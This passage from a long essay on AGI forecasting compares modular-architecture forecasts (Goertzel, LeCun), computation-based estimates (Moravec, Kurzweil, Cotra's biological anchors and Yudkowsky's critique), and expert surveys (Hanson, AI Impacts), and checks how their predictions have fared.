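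Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, replied to the post that the same sensitivity exists inside each module. He said that slightly better behavior might require an enormous change in the mechanism, and that a team adjusting its design step by step could get stuck without knowing why. Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules had this problem but believed that careful analysis could still find a working design, though he did not estimate how long the search would take.

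### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a newer modular design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions. A cost module scores those outcomes, and an actor searches for the actions with the best score. A short-term memory tracks states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task.

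Nearly all of these modules are neural networks that engineers can train together, so each can adjust to the others' errors. This is an advantage over joining programs by hand. But LeCun left some of the hardest problems open, including how the configurator would learn to divide a complicated task into steps.

The paper gave no date for human-level AI. In March 2024 LeCun said on a podcast that it would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That October he wrote that it would take several years, if not a decade. His proposed architecture was the same on both occasions, so it cannot explain why his estimate changed.

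In early 2025 LeCun told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up" language models would not be enough, as Fortune (2025) reports. In the same article Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AGI as early as 2026. LeCun's list of modules led him to a later forecast than Amodei's, although a similar list had led Goertzel to a very early one. Goertzel regarded most of the modules as engineering work that money could speed up, while LeCun regards several of them as unsolved research problems.

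### Money, and the agents of 2025 and 2026

Goertzel's main defense is that nobody made the effort his forecast depended on. OpenCog never had anything like the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have since spent on hardware for training and running AI models. But the AGI-09 respondents, most of whom liked integrated designs, did not think money was the obstacle. When asked to imagine $100 billion in funding (a typing error made it $1 billion on some forms), they changed their dates by only a few years. Some feared that so much money would slow research by drawing scholars into administration. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people.

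The method also contributed to the shortage of money. Investors could see language models improve as developers spent more on them, but by Goertzel and Wigmore's own account, there would have been little to show investors from a partly built mind. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu acknowledged that the complex architectures of their time were only partly implemented and not adequately tested.

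A better defense is that the most capable systems now have several parts. An AI agent of 2025 or 2026 usually combines a trained language model with software, often called scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, tools such as a web browser, and sometimes other agents to work with. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) counts scaffolding as one of four drivers of recent progress, alongside pretraining on large collections of data, reinforcement learning, and giving models more computation while they work on an answer.

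Some researchers have connected language models directly to the older architectures. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* uses language models to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. Both systems use a trained model to supply knowledge that people once had to enter by hand. According to IFLScience, Goertzel told an audience that language models are not themselves the path to AGI but could be one component of Hyperon, OpenCog's successor.

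These systems support the architects' view that a capable mind benefits from a separate memory and a way to act. They give much less support to the idea that engineers would have to build language, reasoning, planning and common sense as separate modules, because one trained network supplies most of those abilities. The scaffolding can do almost nothing without a language model, which can still hold a conversation or write a program on its own.

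The model also makes the parts much easier to connect. Ten tools need only ten connections, one each to the model, instead of the 45 needed to link every pair, and the model can often learn to use a new tool from a written description. Nobody planning a modular mind in 2006 could count on having a component that could learn to use the others from written instructions. Teams of agents look a little like Minsky's society, but their members are often copies of one general model, while Minsky's agents were individually mindless.

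Agents therefore resemble the modular designs, but they are limited evidence that the modular view is correct. LeCun's proposal would be a stricter test, because he expects a separately designed world model to provide abilities that language models will not acquire by getting larger.

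## What changes when forecasters count computation instead of parts?

Another group of forecasters asked when computers would be powerful enough, without first listing the modules a mind would need. They assumed that one general process, probably a form of learning, would produce every ability together once it had enough computation, so nobody had to know how many abilities there were or how to connect them. In the earlier example of ten abilities, this assumption implies the 20-year wait for a single cause rather than the 78-year wait for ten separate discoveries. These forecasters tried to estimate the real wait from the size of the brain and the price of computers.

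### Grounds for expecting one process

The biological argument starts with the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that its regions, including those for sight, touch and movement, look so alike that they probably all perform the same basic operation and differ mainly in their connections. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported on ferrets whose eyes they had connected to the brain's hearing pathway soon after birth. Cells in the hearing region came to respond to the orientation of lines, and the ferrets could use them to see.

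This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Regions of the cortex differ in thickness and in their mix of cells, and much of the brain lies outside the cortex. Adults could also have modules even if the cortex is uniform, because a single learning process could produce one region for faces and another for speech, and an injury could later destroy either one. But what matters for a forecast is whether engineers have to invent each region separately, and if Mountcastle was right, they don't.

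In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) added an argument from genetics that the human brain consists largely of regular structures that learning trims into shape. He pointed out that an insect has about a hundred thousand neurons and a genome of a few hundred million bits, which is thousands of bits per neuron and enough to specify every connection. People have about 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits, or a few hundredths of a bit per neuron, so human genes can't specify the wiring neuron by neuron. A few billion bits could still specify many specialized designs, however.

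Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a similar conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that search and learning, the two methods that keep improving with more computation, had repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made some progress by building in what they knew, but simpler methods running on faster computers then overtook them. Sutton thought the contents of minds were too complex for people to write down, so researchers should build only the methods that can discover them.

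The essay gives no date for AGI and leaves open which learning method will produce it. In a 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that language models were the right method, because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience.

### From the retina to the 2020s

Moravec noticed that robot vision improved about as fast as researchers' computers did. A computer performing a million instructions per second could track a white line, and one performing 100 million could follow a road. To estimate what a computer would need to match a whole person, he started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it well, and robots already had programs that did a similar job.

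The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Hence

1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that factor and got 10^14 instructions per second for the brain. He compared this with Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check on the estimate, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

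The multiplication by 10^5 is the least secure step, because it treats the rest of the brain as 100,000 more retinas. The result also depends on how Moravec measured size. By his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count gives 10^12, a hundredth of his answer. He had used neurons in the 1980s, with somewhat different figures, and got 10^13, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

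Errors of this size don't move the date very far when computers improve exponentially. Moravec believed that computer performance was doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that rate a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the power he thought necessary, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people could be hired for less. He therefore used the trend to estimate when 10^14 instructions per second would cost about $1,000, and arrived at the 2020s.

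Moravec's dates for human-level machines changed more than his method. In 1988 he predicted them by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers, and in 1999 he predicted them by 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). According to the subtitle of his *Rise of the Robots*, machines running at the same 10^14 instructions per second will start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He expected four generations of robots by then, about ten years apart, comparable to lizards, mice, monkeys and people.

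### Kurzweil's brain regions and Legg's single number

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and has kept that date since. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) cites Kurzweil's 2001 estimate that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. Kurzweil's figure for the brain was 200 times Moravec's.

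Kurzweil thought AGI would require the right software as well as enough hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected researchers to get that software by scanning the brain and modeling it one region at a time. He pointed to existing models of parts of the hearing system and the cerebellum, and expected models of the remaining regions by the late 2020s. He therefore based his 2029 date for AGI on a list of parts as well as a trend in computing, and assumed that researchers could understand each region more or less on its own. The leading AI systems of 2026 draw very little on such models, so if AGI does arrive in 2029, it will probably not have come by the route he described.

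The AI Futures Project reports that since 2001 Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, has given a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said he had been persuaded by Kurzweil's argument that computation and data would grow exponentially for decades. He expected this growth to make general learning algorithms more valuable, which would attract people to develop them. His forecast did not require a list of brain regions. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and proposed a formula that expresses it as a single number.

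### What a scaling law predicts

Moravec had to assume that more computation would produce more ability at a steady rate. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured something close to this. They trained language models of many sizes to predict the next word in a text and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. As long as neither data nor model size held training back, the loss L depended on the amount of computation C according to a scaling law:

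L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11 percent, and halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. These gains are small, but they were remarkably regular across many powers of ten.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a forecaster can't use the formula alone to predict when a particular ability will appear. The scaling hypothesis, which Gwern set out in a 2020 essay soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, links lower loss to new abilities. Gwern argued that once researchers have a method that keeps improving with size, larger models will acquire increasingly sophisticated abilities, because these are the easiest way to reduce the loss further. A model can often guess from grammar alone that a noun comes next, but to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" when it has never seen the answer,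 it has to multiply. GPT-3 could translate and do simple arithmetic although nobody had trained it separately for either.

The hypothesis gives a reason to expect abilities to improve together, but it doesn't guarantee that they all will. An ability that affects one word in a million hardly changes the average, so training does little to make a model acquire it. Some abilities, such as remembering the details of a project for months, may not show up in ordinary text at all.

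### Six guesses about training

Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but learning systems use far more during training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed for training. The report forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. This milestone is defined by AI's effect on the world, so it could arrive before or after AGI.

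For a network comparable to the brain, the estimate has four inputs:

1. **Computation per second (F).** Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 operations per second. She allowed ten times as much for an artificial network, because she expected human designs to be less efficient.
2. **Parameters (P).** Networks of the time had a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, which implied about 3 × 10^14 parameters.
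3. **Number of examples.** This grows with the number of parameters as K × P^α, where K and α come from earlier results in machine learning.
4. **Horizon (H).** This is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. Guessing the next word takes about a second, while managing a project might take months.

The amount of training is then

training operations = F × H × K × P^α.

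Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered three ranges for it. She also used three other comparisons. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10^15 operations per second by the 10^9 seconds in 32 years of life to get 10^24 operations. She then raised this about a thousandfold because engineers usually make things less efficiently than nature does. For the evolution anchor, she supposed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a small worm's, which performs 10^4 operations per second. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10^41 operations.

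The table shows the weights Cotra gave these hypotheses and the medians reported by the research group Epoch AI.

| Hypothesis | Comparison | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after a year or more | 10^33 | 10% |
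| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of them | Not estimated | 10% |

The running total of the weights, counted from the top, passes 50 percent at the medium-horizon hypothesis. That hypothesis therefore largely determines the median, and the comparisons with worms and genomes matter much less than they seem to.

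Finally, Cotra estimated when somebody could afford so much training. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Her model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, and she chose 2050 as her median.

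In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. She gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her reasons included faster progress than she had expected, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and more confidence that training with short horizons would be enough.

Cotra's model has no list of abilities, but beliefs about parts still affected it. If a long project consists of short skills that a model can learn separately, trainers can avoid most of the extra computation that a long horizon requires. Cotra gave this possibility as a reason to put some weight on shorter horizons. The medians for the short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, so beliefs about whether long tasks have separable parts could greatly change the estimate.

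### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in an essay made up mostly of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain is a single data point for the third, and it comes from evolution, which works quite differently from engineers.

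He compared computation with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently.

The comparison is a sound objection to treating the brain's figure as the amount of computation AGI needs, but it is less convincing as an objection to counting computation at all. Kaplan's group found that language models improve predictably with more computation, and no similar finding suggests that a computer gets smarter by drawing more power for the same calculations. A forecaster can accept the language-model trend without believing that it reaches AGI at 10^14 operations per second or at any other number taken from biology.

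Yudkowsky's best historical example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 averaged 107 models of several kinds. A larger neural network would not have helped much, because researchers did not yet know how to train deep ones well. So someone in 2007 with a computer as powerful as a brain could not simply have turned that power into intelligence.

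Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late. People seldom lose knowledge, so the amount of computation known to be enough to build an AI tends to fall, and he expected researchers to find a better way to build one than she had assumed long before 2050. Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky objected that a steady rate of improvement cannot represent the invention of new methods. He argued that her rate, projected backward, implied that programmers in 2006 could have matched professional Go players with 8 to 16 times the computation that AlphaGo used in 2016.

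This second argument doesn't fit easily with the first. If we can learn almost nothing from a brain comparison, it is hard to see how anyone can know that the date it gives is too late. Yudkowsky had his imaginary opponent raise this objection, conceded that it was partly fair, and restated his view as two separate claims, that the comparison was uninformative and that he had other reasons to expect AGI sooner. He was reluctant to give dates, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions that he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not altogether seriously. He also admitted that in 1999, as a teenager, he had forecast superhuman AI for 2020.

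Defenders of the method can reply that it was meant only to give a rough upper limit on when AI will become transformative. Epoch AI describes training one huge model as an unusually brute-force approach, so AI could become transformative by another route before such training is affordable. Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the brute-force approach works. He suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, however large it became.

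Events have so far favored Cotra on this point. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, concludes that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. It also credits Yudkowsky with expecting faster progress than Cotra did, either because deep learning would succeed early or because something better would replace it. The first seems to be happening, although he doubted it would. The nearest thing to a new method is giving models more computation while they work on an answer, a practice that spread from 2024. The post describes this as a kink in the trend, not a new paradigm.

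### Why 2050 now looks too late

The largest error in Cotra's forecast was the growth rate of effective computation, which is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data show growth of 10.7-fold. Better algorithms contributed about 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold Cotra expected. That difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

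By a rough calculation, raising the growth rate of effective computation from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year moves the forecast about ten years earlier. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, and the median for the medium horizon is 3 × 10^34. Effective computation grows by that much in about 21 years at the slower rate, which gives 2041, and in about 11 years at the faster rate, which gives 2031. Cotra's own date was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow. John Crox, whose review the blog relies on, put the new figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030.

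Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to two to three years, partly because transformative AI might require progress on several "partially-independent sub-problems", such as vision, language and motor control. The model was designed to do without separable parts, but this adjustment partly relied on them, and it wrongly moved the forecast later. Keeping the 16-month figure would make the 2041 date in the rough calculation only about three years earlier, because even that rate was much too slow.

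Cotra's estimates of the computation required may also have been too high. If effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2026, the best models now have the equivalent of about 10^29 operations in 2020 terms, roughly a thousandth of the short-horizon median. Yet they already finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day, well into her medium-horizon range. This makes the largest requirements in the table look less likely, but it isn't decisive, because these models are not yet transformative in her sense and may need much more computation to become so.

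### Hardware before ability

| Forecast | Expected date | What the forecaster counted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2010, on supercomputers | Running one brain | Hardware arrived, AGI did not |
| Moravec, 1999 | 2040 | Running one brain | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | Computing power and models of brain regions | Open |
| Legg, 2001 | 50% by 2028 | Growth in computation and data | Open |
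| Cotra, 2020 | 50% by 2050, for transformative AI | Training a brain-like network | Open, probably too late |
| Cotra, 2022 | 50% by 2040, for transformative AI | The same, with revised inputs | Open |

The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record compared with what most people of the time would have said. A forecast of the late 2020s looks more reasonable now than it did in 2000. But a forecaster can choose a good date for bad reasons, and Moravec's and Kurzweil's reasons can be checked separately from their dates.

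Moravec was right about hardware. Yudkowsky says that supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second in 2008, two years before Moravec's date, but they were already faster by then. The Foresight Institute rated IBM's Blue Gene above 10^14 before IBM had built Roadrunner, its next record holder, which began running in 2008. Moravec's price forecast also did well. In 2022 Nvidia released a graphics card that could perform about 8 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,600, or about $900 in 1998 money.

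If matching the brain's speed were enough, Blue Gene should have been able to run something like a human mind, but in the mid-2000s computers could not reliably tell a cat from a dog. Moravec's 1998 paper partly answers this objection, because he expected supercomputers to reach the brain's power long before anyone could afford to use them for AI. But cost was only one obstacle. At 10^14 operations per second, training GPT-3 would have taken 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Moravec knew that robots would have to learn, and suggested training them on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as their own processors, but he left training out of the calculation that produced his date. Researchers also had to discover how to train large networks, which he could not have learned from a graph of computer prices.

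Kurzweil's date of 2029 has held up better than his reasons for it. The same graphics card, released a year before his deadline for a $1,000 computer to match the brain, was more than 200 times too slow by the ordinary measure and more than ten times too slow even with its fastest low-precision arithmetic. The models of brain regions did not supply the software either. AI still advanced fast enough for 2029 to remain plausible, so neither condition seems to have been necessary.

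Even such large errors in estimating the computation required change the forecast date relatively little, because available computation grows exponentially. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^13, but effective computation growing 10.7-fold a year would cross that gap in less than 13 years, if someone could pay for it. Forecasters with quite different pictures of the brain could therefore arrive at similar dates, so a roughly correct date is weak evidence for any of those pictures. Their more general claim, that giving learning systems more computation would improve many abilities at once, is better supported.

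Recent measurements fit that claim. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reports a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is ahead of that trend. A single score can hide weaknesses in particular abilities. No score on the index corresponds to AGI, so forecasters still have the problem Yudkowsky described of knowing how fast the number is rising but not how far it has to go. At 14 points a year, someone who thinks AGI requires 30 more points will expect it in about two years, and someone who thinks it requires 150 will expect it in about eleven.

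## How well have experts done when dating abilities one at a time?

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, tried to measure how far AI still had to go by asking specialists how much of the distance their subfields had covered. The research group AI Impacts has since surveyed many researchers about when AI will be able to do particular tasks and jobs. The dates they gave in 2016 looked accurate for several years, but those given in 2022 soon proved too late, largely because language models gained many abilities at once.

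### Five percent in twenty years

Hanson asked people who had worked in a subfield for about twenty years how far it had come in that time, as a share of the whole distance to human-level ability. He guessed 5 to 10 percent for his own area, reasoning with probabilities, and colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. At a constant rate,

total time = 20 years ÷ share covered,

so 10 percent implies 200 years and 5 percent implies 400. Twenty of those years had already passed. Hanson's own conclusion was that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

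He kept collecting answers until 2017. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a subfield to fit whatever has gone well.

| Subfield | Specialist | Share covered in 20 years | Remaining time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | Already past human level | None |
| Language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 years |
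| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 years |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 years |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Over 1,980 years |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 years |

To get one date from this table, a forecaster needs a rule for combining the rows. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that AI reaches human level when the median subfield does, which puts human-level AI 372 years after 2020. But half the subfields would still be below human level then. If AGI requires every subfield to reach human level, the same answers imply a wait of about four thousand years.

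Both rules treat the subfields as separate projects that progress at their own speeds. A single advance that helped with language, analogies and explanations would make three rows of the table wrong at once. Hanson considered such advances unlikely. In a conversation that AI Impacts summarized, he doubted that progress in AI would be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

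The assumption of a constant rate is also hard to defend. If computers doubled in power every two years, researchers in 2012 had about a thousand times as much computation as in 1992. Another 372 years of the same growth would multiply it by about 10^56. Multiplying the computation used to train GPT-3 by that factor gives about 10^79 operations, whereas Cotra's estimate for the whole evolution of animal brains was 10^41. No computer could perform that many operations, so the conditions of 1992 to 2012 can't last another 372 years. The share covered may also grow exponentially. If it doubled every four years, a subfield at 5 percent would reach 100 percent in about 17 years.

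AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016. The researchers considered where their area was when they started in it, where it was now, and where it would have to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied". They then estimated what fraction of the distance AI had covered from that starting point to human-level abilities.

The 107 usable answers implied a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's 15 or so acquaintances. Experience explains part of the difference. The eight people with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, while those with less than ten implied 24. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen. Two-thirds of the respondents said progress was accelerating, which supports the idea that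 most of it was recent.

Respondents who named a broad area, such as "machine learning", implied that it would take 32 years to reach human level, and those who named a narrow area implied 44. The estimate for broad areas should be at least as long as the one for narrow areas, because software that had reached human level across machine learning should also have reached it in each part.

Cardie's estimate put human-level language processing in the 2090s, and Mitchell's put human-level analogies in the late 2300s. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy problem at least as well as college students. Mitchell and Martha Lewis replied that GPT-3's accuracy fell much more than people's when the problems used an unfamiliar alphabet, so the result did not show a fully human ability. Even so, the change since 2012 seems larger than another few percent.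 Dollar's low figure for grasping looks less wrong, since robot hands still lag well behind human hands.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times, writing to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading conferences. The first two surveys covered two conferences, and the 2023 survey covered six publication venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 15 percent of those it reached that year replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results. Each survey asked separately about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

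| Survey | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Median date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

HLMI requires machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, while FAOL requires that someone could build such machines for each occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in 2023.

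An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, FAOL looks slightly easier, because its wording allows a different machine for each job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents expected it so much later.

One possible reason is that respondents imagined many separate projects. Before reaching the FAOL question, they had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and truck drivers may well assume that each job needs its own breakthrough. In 2023 the forecast wait was 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL, a ratio of 3.9, which is the same ratio the earlier calculation gave for ten independent abilities compared with one. A belief in only ten independent parts could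 therefore produce a gap this large, though the match doesn't prove that anyone reasoned this way.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called the unpacking effect, outside AI. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58 percent. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 percent. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they otherwise overlook. In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that people also expected a task, such as holiday shopping, to take longer if they first listed its steps.

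The list of occupations could have had the same effect on the FAOL answers. But everyone who answered the FAOL question had seen the list, so the surveys can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the word "occupation". Even if unpacking led to the later date, that date isn't necessarily the mistaken one. Kruger and Evans found that listing the steps usually made estimates more realistic, because people tend to underestimate how long their own plans will take.

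Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", though their data offer little support for this. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), health care (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Most of these jobs are not mainly manual. Researchers also expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, sooner than they expected AI to write a high-quality machine learning paper from scratch.

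Some respondents may have ignored the instructions and estimated when AI would be adopted in every job, which could take far longer than inventing it. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so fears of war or collapse could also have led them to give later dates for FAOL.

A question's wording can change these dates even when it has nothing to do with whether intelligence has parts. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance of HLMI, and the other half for the chance of HLMI by given years. The answers implied a wait of 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. Many researchers evidently had no settled date in mind, so a list of jobs would easily influence their answers.

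They also don't seem to have built their overall dates from dates for the parts. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics in about 2050, three years after their date for HLMI, when AI could do every task better than people.

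### One curve from two questions

Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He treated HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking about the same event and combined them into a single forecast of a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He also found that people had reported the earlier HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date.

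Besides combining the questions, Adamczewski took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year, whereas Grace and colleagues had averaged them. The median gives extreme answers less influence. Using it had a large effect on the result, and he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He also replaced the curves that the earlier analysis had fitted to each person's answers. Some of those curves had fitted badly, but replacing them made little difference overall.

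The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts appears in the raw answers, so the method of averaging did not create it. Asked when the chance would reach 50 percent, the median respondent gave 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Asked about fixed periods, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 40 years, but gave FAOL only a 10 percent chance within 50.

Adamczewski also found that, for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave FAOL almost no chance and another considered it nearly certain. The published date of 2116 averages these two groups and describes neither very well. Answers about HLMI did not divide so sharply. This is consistent with people reading the FAOL question in different ways, although they may simply have disagreed about it.

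If the two questions describe the same event, 2073 is a fair summary of what the sample believed. But if some respondents were estimating when AI would be adopted or when capable robots would arrive, the combined curve mixes different events and its median is not a forecast of any of them. Either way, Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year, because the middle half of respondents gave chances between 1 and 60 percent for 2048.

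### Thirty-two milestones

Dates for narrower tasks are easier to check. The 2016 survey asked about 32 of them, and the 2022 survey repeated the list in the same words. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared both sets of dates with events up to 2023. The table shows some of these dates, along with a later result for the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

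| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no agreed answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
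| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

By Alexander's count, the 2016 respondents expected six milestones too early and six too late, and they were seldom far off. Nine of the milestones in the 2022 survey had been reached, all sooner than respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of being reached so soon. Some of these milestones had already been reached when they answered.

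Alexander's explanation is that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, and give the same number whenever anyone asks. If the abilities happened to arrive in 2022, this habit would on average produce accurate dates in the 2016 survey and inaccurate ones in the 2022 survey. The dates only partly fit this explanation, because they would have moved six years later between the surveys if respondents had always given the same number, and the median shift was three years.

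The 2022 errors were related. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones at once, including answering factual questions, answering questions with no agreed answer, and explaining an AI's moves in a game. Researchers had expected these five to take between four and ten years. All five came from training a language model and then training it further to answer users helpfully, rather than from building a separate system for each.

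This affects how much anyone can learn from a score. If the errors in n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average is about as informative as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 32 milestones and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Even at 0.1 it is only about eight. The 2016 respondents may therefore have been lucky once or twice, not twelve times, and the 2022 respondents may have made one large mistake about language models that shows up in most of their answers.

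Researchers were also poor at predicting which abilities would come first. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys they expected AI to master Angry Birds early, and in 2022 they expected that to happen first.

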